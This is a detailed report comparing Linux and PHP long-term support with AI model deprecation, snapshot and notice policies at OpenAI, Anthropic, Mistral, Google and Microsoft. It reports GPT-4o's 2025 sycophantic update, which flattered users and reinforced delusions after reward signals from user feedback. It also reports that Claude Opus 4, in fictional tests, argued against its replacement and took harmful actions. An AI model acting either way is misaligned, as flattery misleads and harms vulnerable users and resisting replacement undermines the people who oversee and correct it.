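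Kroah-Hartman disagreed that constant updating was unrealistic. He pointed to Android, which updates billions of devices with "one very-overworked developer guiding it all", and to Debian for those who can't follow the newest kernel or pay for support. The Android example also weakens his argument, since so much depends on one overworked person. He expected the mess to last at least 18 months and told people to keep updating throughout.

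Others see more value in a kernel that receives only fixes, because it gets little new code and therefore few new faults. Verbücheln (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, added that an LTS kernel built with only the parts a small device needs should change little at each update. The backlog of old bugs may also be finite. Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, agreed, provided developers use the same tools to check new code before accepting it.

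An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a kernel has 1,000 undiscovered holes and researchers find 100 a month. On the frozen version, maintainers manage to backport 90 of every 100 fixes. After ten months, researchers have found all the original holes, but 100 are still open and publicly known. The newest version gets every fix, but its new features add 30 holes a month, so after ten months it has 300 holes that nobody has found yet. The frozen version has fewer holes, but an attacker can look up all of them. If its maintainers could backport 99 of every 100 fixes, only ten holes would remain, and the frozen version would probably be safer.

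Much therefore depends on the share of fixes that reach the old version, and nobody in the dispute offered a measurement. Kroah-Hartman's "thousands" suggests that older kernels miss many fixes, though many of those entries would be irrelevant to most machines.

The advice to keep updating also relies on the kernel developers taking what Wheeler calls "extreme" steps to make sure that a new version doesn't break existing programs. A commenter on the news site LWN who has worked in very small teams said that few other projects do this. For such teams, retesting everything at each update takes time away from their own product, and a big migration every five to ten years is easier to plan. farnz (2025), in *Rust compiler support works differently*, replied that at three companies where he had worked, the smallest with three developers, frequent small updates took less time in total. A fault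 is easier to trace among last week's changes than among 15 years of them. In his view, fixing regressions quickly may now be worth more than promising to avoid them. This is one person's experience, and he acknowledged that it works only when users can talk to the developers of the software they depend on.

A business that builds on an AI model is more like the small team, because it has to retest its application with each new model.

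Tarreau expects the flood of security reports to change habits more widely. In a comment reposted as *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, he predicted that developers who publish a program and then disappear will have to maintain it properly or stop offering it for general use. After a few messy years, he thinks software will be much better, at about the standard of the years before 2000, when companies tested it far more because they shipped it on discs and couldn't easily correct it.

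### Longer support and faster delivery

In February 2026, before the worst of the flood, Kroah-Hartman extended support for three series. Support for 6.6 now ends in December 2027 instead of 2026, while 6.12 is supported until December 2028, two years longer than planned, and 6.18 until the same month. He attributed the extensions to discussions with companies and with Levin (It's FOSS's *Your Linux LTS Kernel Will Be Supported Longer Than You Thought*). A separate project, CIP, plans to maintain 6.1 and 6.12 into the 2030s. When alspnost mentioned this in *LLTS* (2026), Levin warned that CIP covers only a very narrow set of hardware and settings. The 6.6 and 6.12 series were among those that did not get the Copy Fail fix until 30 April.

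In May, after Copy Fail and several similar flaws, the Linux user Artem Tashkinov proposed that the kernel team stop publishing numbered updates such as 7.0.4 and 7.0.5. *Shifting the x.y.z Stable Tree to a Continuous, Signed Patch-Stream Model* (Tashkinov, 2026) suggests that the team instead publish each fix as soon as it passes its checks, in one continuous signed list. Anyone who needed a specific version for legal reasons could use automatic snapshots, taken about every 48 hours.

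Kroah-Hartman answered point by point within an hour and a half. He wrote that the stable kernels were already a continuous stream that moved forward once a week, and that an extra release took about a minute to make. He asked who had requested this and, if companies couldn't restart their machines to install a new kernel, why not fix that.

Three weeks later Tashkinov replied that the minute covered only the kernel team's work. Distributions have to rebuild, test and publish their own packages for every release, and restarting thousands of busy servers is risky. Distributions that can't wait for the next release each choose their own fixes from the queue. His description of the burden is convincing, but the remedy would mainly reduce packaging work. Distributions would still have to test each fix, and administrators would still have to restart their machines.

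### The race to install a fix

As with Chrome, attackers can study a fix once it is public, and the kernel's newest reporting rules make some bugs public sooner. Developers used to keep some flaws secret under an embargo until a fix was ready. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) described the new rules on 1 December. Reporters must now treat a bug found with AI help as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same one within a day. The fix goes to the public mailing lists with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug, and the code that triggers it goes only to the maintainers. Other flaws can usually stay private for no more than seven days.

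The reasoning is sound for people on the newest kernel, but users of an old series also have to wait for the fix to enter mainline and for somebody to adapt it. Anyone can read the fix during that time.

PHP had its own emergency on 21 October 2026, when its developers released fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. A developer had seen the first signs of one of them in 2024, but the repair stalled, and AI-assisted research in August 2026 proved how serious it was (David (2026), in *Check Your PHP Version*). Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that far more activity followed soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation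 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found confirmed attacks but no mass campaign in the first days.

PHP's developers fixed four series, 8.2 to 8.5, on the same day, but installing the fixes took longer. Operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Checking the version number could mislead them. The fixed release in the 8.3 series was 8.3.36, yet a fully repaired Ubuntu 24.04 server still reported 8.3.6 because Ubuntu had backported the fix (sonic0002, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Conversely, a server that nobody has restarted can keep running the old code after the new version is on its disk.

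A company that serves a model from its own computers can avoid most of this race, because a tightened filter reaches every customer at once. People who have downloaded a model's weights are in the same position as the PHP operators. Customers of a hosted model have a worse version of the Ubuntu problem, since they can't inspect the system to see whether the provider has repaired a fault without changing the model's name. They would need the provider to publish something like Red Hat's notices, naming each fault and giving the date it was repaired.

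## OpenAI: dated snapshots, moving names and GPT-4o

When Debian and the kernel maintainers release a long-term version, they say roughly how many years they will support it. A developer who starts using an OpenAI model knows only how much notice the company intends to give before withdrawing it.

### Three states and a minimum notice

According to the schedule that OpenAI published in November 2026, a model in its API is active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced shutdown date. A deprecated model works until its shutdown date, after which the standard API refuses requests for it. OpenAI emails customers who use the model when it announces the date. Customers' software can also look up the date through the API.

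OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, and at least three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as models tuned for coding or chat. It may withdraw a preview model at much shorter notice, such as two weeks, and advises against building anything important on one. It can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it.

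None of this commits OpenAI to repairing anything. In August, OpenAI still used "legacy" for models that no longer received updates, which at least acknowledged that support could end before access did. The three states in the November version all concern access.

The schedule and OpenAI's launch dates together show how long each model will have been in service.

| Model | Available from | Shutdown | Days in service | Days of notice |
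|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 910 | 92 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 891 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 640 | 92 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 604 | 183 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 | 183 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 504 | 182 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 24 February 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 401 | 182 |
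| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 380 | 182 |
| GPT Image 2 | 21 April 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 295 | 92 |

Most of the start dates come from the snapshots' names and can be off by a day or so. For GPT-5.3-Codex, which GitHub Copilot offers with long-term support, OpenAI gave twice the notice it guarantees for a coding variant.

GPT-5 was active for 308 days before OpenAI announced its end, and it will have been deprecated for more than a third of the time it was available. If the insurer imagined earlier began testing GPT-5 four months after launch and took two months over it, the model would start sorting claims in February 2026. The insurer would hear in June that the model was ending, and would need a tested successor by 11 December. It would get ten months of use from GPT-5, whereas Debian 12 gets five years of fixes.

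The newer models in the table have shorter lives, partly because of how OpenAI's list works. A model launched in 2026 can appear on a list of retirements from November 2026 only if its life is short. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, isn't on the list, although the younger GPT-5.4 nano is. Still, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 lasted 1,228 days, and the longest-lived model in the table will last about three-quarters as long. OpenAI shut the snapshot down on 23 October 2026, a date that *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirmed.

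Customers who move to the model OpenAI recommends may soon have to move again. In June 2026 the company told users of GPT Image 1.5 to switch to GPT Image 2 by 1 December. On 10 November it announced that GPT Image 2 would itself close on 10 February, ten weeks after that deadline. GPT Image 1.5 had received six months' notice, and in August OpenAI's policy didn't treat image generators separately, but by November the policy put them in the class that gets three months' notice. Customers had probably chosen GPT Image 2 expecting the longer period.

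### Fine-tuned models and dedicated capacity

Some customers fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. The insurer might use several thousand old claims to teach the model how its staff decide them. The fine-tuned version can't run without OpenAI's base model, and OpenAI shuts both down on the same day.

OpenAI used to be more generous to owners of fine-tuned models. According to a table that a developer posted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI closed the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but let fine-tuned versions run until October 2026.

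Replacing a fine-tuned model at OpenAI is also becoming impossible for most customers. In May 2026 the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. Everyone else had until 6 January 2027 to start new training jobs, but Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reported that OpenAI later brought that date forward to 15 December 2026. An insurer that loses its fine-tuned GPT-4o in January will therefore be unable to train a successor there. It can put its old claims into the prompt of a newer model or train a model elsewhere.

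The one way to keep using a model after its shutdown date is to buy dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for one customer, which OpenAI will sell in some cases. On the schedule, the company refers interested customers to its sales team and gives no price, maximum duration or promise of repairs. The arrangement resembles Freexian's Extended LTS, except that OpenAI's customers would be paying for continued access and not for fixes.

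### What a name tells a customer

A dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` makes it fairly clear what a customer is getting. Undated names are less predictable. According to the developer's table in *Deprecation notice*, `gpt-4o` pointed to the August 2024 snapshot even though OpenAI had published a newer one that November. An alias can thus point to the same snapshot for two years. By contrast, OpenAI released or updated `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, at intervals of three to six weeks.

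Some of the newest models have no dated name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* explains that snapshots let developers lock in a version to keep its behaviour consistent, and lists `gpt-5.6-sol` as the only snapshot. OpenAI may well keep the weights behind that name fixed, but if it changed them, the customer's code and logs would look the same.

OpenAI has also repaired part of a model without changing the model's name. On 13 March 2026 it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. It said that some uses might improve and that customers needn't do anything. This is the kind of fix that a long-term-support channel would need, and OpenAI announced it publicly. But an auditor who had tested the model on photographs the day before would have had to test it again. A February notice about GPT-5.2 was more useful to auditors, because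 OpenAI stated that it had made the model about 40% faster without changing the weights.

Mixing up aliases and snapshots makes retirement notices harder to follow. In April 2026 OpenAI announced the end of about 30 models at once, to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". Developers in *Deprecation notice* called the list unprecedented. The list named the alias `gpt-4-turbo` without saying what would happen to the snapshot behind it, and gave an October date for a model that had already shut down in March. One developer called the stated reasons "simply not a good enough reason" to shut down models that people had depended on for years. Another was considering Mistral's models or ones with published weights.

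### The sycophantic update of April 2025

People who use the ChatGPT app can't pin a snapshot. Even when they could choose "GPT-4o" from a menu, that name worked like an alias. OpenAI made five major updates to the model behind it between May 2024 and May 2025, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* said of an August 2024 update that measuring and explaining exactly how the answers had changed was still a research problem.

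On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In the release notes, OpenAI promised a model that was more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes", but the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model even supported delusions.

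The cause was probably a combination of changes. In one stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also made changes to memory and added fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Debian's release team guards against the same problem by comparing a proposed package with the version users have, not just with the last upload.

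OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its automated behaviour tests were generally good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

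A longer A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can do well on that measure for a long time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Yet user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring made the problem clear within two days of full release. A slow channel for models would therefore need both more time and early users who describe faults in their own words, as users of Debian unstable do.

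The fault reached so many people because everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT was on the same moving name. The rollout took two days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A business that had pinned a dated snapshot in the API should have noticed no change.

Recovery was also quick. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback was possible only because OpenAI could still serve the old version. It reverted the whole update instead of trying to remove the sycophancy and keep the other improvements, as a Debian maintainer does when reverting a package by uploading "4.2+really4.1".

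The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin. Willison (2025) compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. In it OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions
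- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The later release notes give a mixed picture of how well this worked. Automated monitoring detected more flagged content with a new version of another model, o4-mini, but only after release, so OpenAI withdrew that version on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. In January 2026 the company shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings and, by accident, at a third. It corrected the accident on 4 February, and the notes mention the January change only in that day's entry. For several 2026 updates to ChatGPT's style, the notes briefly describe the improvement and list no limitations.

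### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison pointed out that someone who relied on the older model for advice about their life could experience this as "a sudden and unpleasant loss". Users protested, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them they would get ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

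On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is short notice compared with the 90 days OpenAI gave ChatGPT users in May to leave o3. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now had the warmth and the help with creative work that subscribers had missed, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage may understate demand. If it counts all users, most of them may have been on free accounts that couldn't select GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be half a million people. However, eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* noted that every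 additional model needs support, evaluation and safety monitoring, so serving half a million people would still cost money.

Users gave several reasons for keeping GPT-4o. In *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a user who felt the same way about GPT-4.1 described writing fiction with it and feeling "valued and seen" when it matched their enthusiasm. A developer in *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint* reported that possible replacements refused more requests and used a narrower vocabulary, which mattered for software built around a persistent character. Another forum member disputed several of the post's factual claims. The #keep4o campaign (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and cited OpenAI's promise of plenty of notice.

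Many of these people would have been satisfied with a pinned version, but OpenAI never offered the one they wanted. In March 2025 it said it planned to publish the improved ChatGPT model as a dated snapshot within weeks, but its retirement schedules list no dated version of the main GPT-4o model later than November 2024. A user in the thread *GPT4o*, who had built an app with a lasting memory, asked for a snapshot of the current model because the 2024 ones were clearly different. Developers could reach the ChatGPT version only through the moving name `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which OpenAI shut down on 17 February 2026 after 91 days' notice. The company recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` as a replacement and shut that down in July.

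The safety case against GPT-4o concerns the same warmth. After the April update, OpenAI said that sycophancy raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Rolling back the update removed the worst version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes critics' view that the remaining version still tended to flatter users and reinforce delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) took up the subject after the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

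Users' affection for GPT-4o is weak evidence for or against retiring it. The April A/B test had already shown that people can like a version for the quality that makes it harmful. But someone who prefers a warm writing partner hasn't necessarily been harmed, and suddenly losing the model could hurt a person who depends on it. It would help most to know how often GPT-4o harmed people compared with the models that replaced it. OpenAI didn't include that figure in its retirement announcement or cite safety as a reason.

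If the critics are right, keeping GPT-4o unchanged for years would itself have been dangerous. Maintainers can backport a fix for a known hole in an LTS kernel, but GPT-4o's tendency to agree with people was spread through its answers and was part of what its users wanted to keep. OpenAI had a partial remedy that didn't change the weights. By October 2025, when a conversation showed acute distress, ChatGPT was sending it to a GPT-5 model, even if the user had selected an older non-reasoning model. This protected people in the most serious cases that the system recognised, but it did little about everyday flattery and meant that users who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it.

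### Ninety-two days for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that nothing was changing in the API for now, and businesses went on using the dated snapshots. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 14 January 2027. It gave 92 days' notice for models that had been generally available for well over a year.

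Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's policy requires at least six months' notice. A developer on the OpenAI Developer Forum also complained of a shutdown "without required notice", but nobody had replied by mid-November. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period in its schedule and doesn't appear to have explained it anywhere else. Its page still listed the January date when Digital Matters checked on 26 November.

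The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, but OpenAI hasn't said that either applies. A safety reason is possible given GPT-4o's history in ChatGPT, but it fits these models poorly. The two GPT-4o snapshots date from 2024, before the sycophantic update, and OpenAI will have served them for eleven months after retiring the ChatGPT version. The announcement also covers GPT-4.1 and two small models, which weren't at the centre of that dispute. An undisclosed legal demand or newly discovered flaw could still explain the short notice.

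The models also don't resemble the chat, coding and research variants that OpenAI gives as examples of its three-month class. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 the full six months. Unless OpenAI has an undisclosed safety or compliance reason, the developers are right that it broke its rule.

The shorter period matters most to small organisations that set up a chatbot or website plugin in 2024 and haven't looked at it since. Many plugins call the bare name `gpt-4o-mini`, which isn't in OpenAI's table of affected snapshots, so owners who search their code for the listed names could miss it. Digital Matters advises them to assume that the bare names will stop working too. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per unit of text but reasons before answering by default. This can slow replies, raise the total cost and break older code that connects the model to other tools.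 The last weeks for testing fall over Christmas and New Year. Under the six-month rule, the old models would have kept running until at least 14 April.

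## Anthropic, Mistral, Google and Microsoft: support periods and notice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guarantees much less notice than OpenAI's usual six months, but it tells customers at launch roughly how long a new model will last. For each active model, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a date before which the company does not intend to retire it, normally a year after release. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, that date is 22 September 2027.

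### A year from launch, then 60 days

Anthropic labels each model active, legacy, deprecated or retired. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no further updates and may be deprecated next, although no model was labeled legacy in early December 2026. Deprecated and retired match OpenAI's deprecated and shut down. Anthropic announces each retirement at least 60 days ahead and emails customers who use the model through its own API. It advises customers who use Claude through another company's cloud to check the dates themselves.

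| Model | Retirement announced | Retired | Days in service | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 508 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 676 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 495 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 365 | 114 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 774 | 60 |
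| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 397 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 61 |

The days in service run from the date in each model's name, which can be days or weeks before its release. Haiku 3, a small model, lasted about 25 months, while Opus 4.1 lasted one year.

Anthropic's notice periods fell from about six months to two. In autumn 2024, its *Model Deprecations* page promised six months' notice, with a 60-day exception for the little-used Claude 1 models, and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. Anthropic sold the June 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5 under that promise but gave its users 76 days' notice.

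The one-year minimum helps customers who adopt a model early. If the imaginary insurer had started testing Opus 4.1 four months after launch and taken two months over it, it could have used the model for six months, compared with ten for GPT-5. It would then have had 61 days to test a successor, which takes it two months. After the first year, customers can count only on the 60 days' notice. Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date on 15 October 2026 and was still active in early December.

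### Which Claude names stay fixed

Older Claude models have a date in their name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Newer names, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, have no date, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that they are also snapshots. From the 4.6 generation on, the company does not change the weights or configuration behind a name, and any updated version gets a new one. A developer could easily mistake such a name for an alias. The undated names of earlier models are aliases, so `claude-sonnet-4-5` pointed to the latest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's commitment for the newer names is clearer than the one OpenAI gives for `gpt-5.6-sol`, although customers still have to trust that Anthropic keeps it.

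The commitment does not cover the serving software. Anthropic can change the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, and the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities. The company acknowledges that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

The API can also change while the model stays the same. Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's API removed temperature and two related settings for every model, and a request that includes any of them returns an error. Older models such as Haiku 4.5 still accept these settings under earlier API versions, so a customer who set a low temperature to make answers more consistent has to pin the API version as well as the model. Anthropic suggests steering the model through the prompt instead, but this is a weaker substitute because an instruction to be consistent does not remove the randomness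 in how the model chooses words.

### The cost of serving old models

Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

This is plausible because a hosted model takes up computers even when few people use it. The provider has to keep the weights loaded on its chips, keep spare capacity for busy periods, and monitor the model. Suppose each model needs at least 20 machines. Ten old models would take up at least 200 machines that could be running a new one. If one model's users fall from 10,000 to 100, it still needs its 20 machines, so the cost per user rises a hundredfold.

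Debian's users run old releases on their own computers, and its main expense is fixing faults, whereas an AI company pays to keep an old model running even if it never repairs anything.

Costs that rise in proportion to the number of models are a reason not to keep every model, but they don't rule out keeping a few. In early December 2026 Anthropic listed 16 active models and two deprecated ones that still worked. If all of them cost the same to serve, one more would add about 6% to the total. A company that chose one model every 18 months and kept it for three years would serve only two such models at a time. The real cost could be higher, because models differ in size and chips are scarce. But 15 of the 16 active models came out in 2026, so the number of models Anthropic has to serve is due in large part to its own pace of release.

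Other companies also cite capacity. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so that it could serve both existing users and new applications. A provider of long-lived models could likewise close an old model to new users long before retiring it.

### Preserved weights and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models it uses heavily inside the company. Anthropic called this a small, low-cost first step.

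A preserved model is a file in storage, and the businesses that built on it can't send it requests. To bring it back, Anthropic would need to free up chips, adapt the model to its current serving software, and set up filters and monitoring. If Anthropic cooperates, preservation could still help an investigator find out years later why a model gave a harmful answer, but the promise doesn't cover the filters and other software that surrounded the model at the time.

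Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The company also thinks models might have interests that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative reason. It interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, but does not commit to acting on them.

Anthropic's safety reason is that some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, mostly by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. These situations were artificial, and longer service would only postpone replacement, but keeping old models available might make retirement less of a threat to them.

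Anthropic has so far made one exception to its practice of ending access to retired models. Claude Opus 3 retired on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it in the Claude app, and developers can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, many users and researchers found the model's character especially compelling, and the company set up a newsletter for the model's essays. Businesses that need a stable tool would probably have chosen a different model to keep. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, and it has not promised an end date or repairs for Opus 3.

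### Mistral's rule on silent updates

The French company Mistral states in its *Model lifecycle policy*, for each stage of a model's life, whether it may change the model without telling anyone. Most providers are vague about this.

| Stage | Silent updates | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Labs (experimental) | Yes | 1 month |
| Public Preview | Yes | 1 month |
| General Availability | No | 6 months |
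| Deprecated | No | Already running |

Preview models cost the same as finished ones, even though they can change while customers are using them. In return, customers get early access, much as users of Debian unstable do.

Mistral has two kinds of alias. `mistral-medium-latest` is updated to each new generation, while `mistral-medium-3` is updated only to versions within the third generation. `mistral-medium-3-5` is a fixed version. Mistral warns that an alias's price and behaviour can both change without notice, and recommends pinning a fixed version for precise control.

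Mistral's policy sets no minimum life. The company announces a model's deprecation as soon as a replacement is ready, even if the replacement is only a preview. If a successor arrived three months after a model's launch, Mistral could retire the older model six months later, giving it a life of nine months. Anthropic's customers would have a year in that case but might get only 60 days' warning. Mistral's longer notice is better for a business that tests slowly, while one that wants to plan a budget at launch would benefit more from Anthropic's minimum life.

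### Google sends old names to new models

Google sells its Gemini models through two services with separate rules. Developers can sign up for the Gemini API directly, while Google Cloud's Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI, is aimed at larger organisations.

On the Gemini API, Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview model or moves a "latest" alias, but in February 2026 it gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google recommends stable models for production because they "usually don't change".

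Google has also replaced stable models within months of release. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, 56 days after launch, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have emailed customers. On the same day, it redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had been available for 142 days, to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

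Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to its notices collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The change comes nine weeks after Argon's release and with 14 days' notice. Google warns that Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, which can make each request slower and more expensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted about 17 months. In September, Google said it would serve the 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave notice 45 days later, on 2 November, and began redirecting requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash on 1 December.

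A retired Claude name returns an error, which stops the application but alerts its owner to the change. A redirected Gemini name keeps working but calls a new model. That suits the owner of a small chatbot who never reads release notes. But a model the insurer had never tested would be sorting its claims, even though the insurer had pinned a stable name. If the insurer's logs recorded only the name it requested, the new model's decisions would appear under the old model's name.

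Redirection can also break an application. Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't accept some settings that worked with 2.5 Pro, and it checks certain tool requests more strictly, so developers have to change their code even though Google has chosen the replacement.

Google Cloud retires models more gradually. Under its rules as of May 2026, it announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. It closes the model to new users a month before that date, and requests for a retired model typically fail. It has also postponed retirements, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro's date from 17 June 2026 to no earlier than 16 October. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced in September that an image model due to close in October would stay available until March 2027. Extensions help customers who are late, but customers can't plan around them before they are announced.

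### Microsoft's eighteen months and automatic upgrades

Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and others through its Foundry service. Under the policy in place in May 2026, a generally available model normally lasts 18 months, and customers can look up its retirement date from the first day. After 12 months the model closes to new customers. Microsoft sends a reminder at least 60 days before retirement, or 30 days for previews, and does not grant extensions. It can retire a model sooner because of a security or compliance problem.

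This is the longest standard period among the four companies, but newer models often get less. In the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have 18 months, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have about 12. The policy allows model developers to set a shorter period.

For most types of deployment, Microsoft lets customers choose whether and when it upgrades them to a replacement model. One setting upgrades the application whenever Microsoft adopts a new default version, and another waits until the current model retires. A third never upgrades, so the application stops working when the model retires. The insurer could choose the third setting and get an error instead of an untested model. Google's redirection doesn't offer this choice. Microsoft customers who reserve computing capacity always migrate manually.

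Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved. Customers may be unable to test the replacement under the conditions in which they will use it. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1 for customers whose deployments ran in a single region. It had not offered GPT-5.1 on that type of deployment before then, although those customers could have tested the model through Microsoft's global service.

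On Foundry, the word "deprecated" can also mislead anyone who automates the check. Microsoft's web pages use it for a model that still works for existing customers, but in the data that a program reads, it means the model is no longer available.

### One model, several retirement dates

The same model can retire on different days depending on which company serves it. The Microsoft dates below come from its June 2026 schedule, which the company may have revised since.

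| Model | Retirement at its developer | Retirement at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 |

Whether Microsoft or OpenAI offers a model for longer depends on the model. Microsoft was due to retire GPT-4.1 three months before OpenAI but will keep GPT-5 eight weeks longer. The difference is greatest for fine-tuned models, which Microsoft keeps running for a year after it retires the base model. An insurer that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through Microsoft could use its model nine months longer than one that did so through OpenAI.

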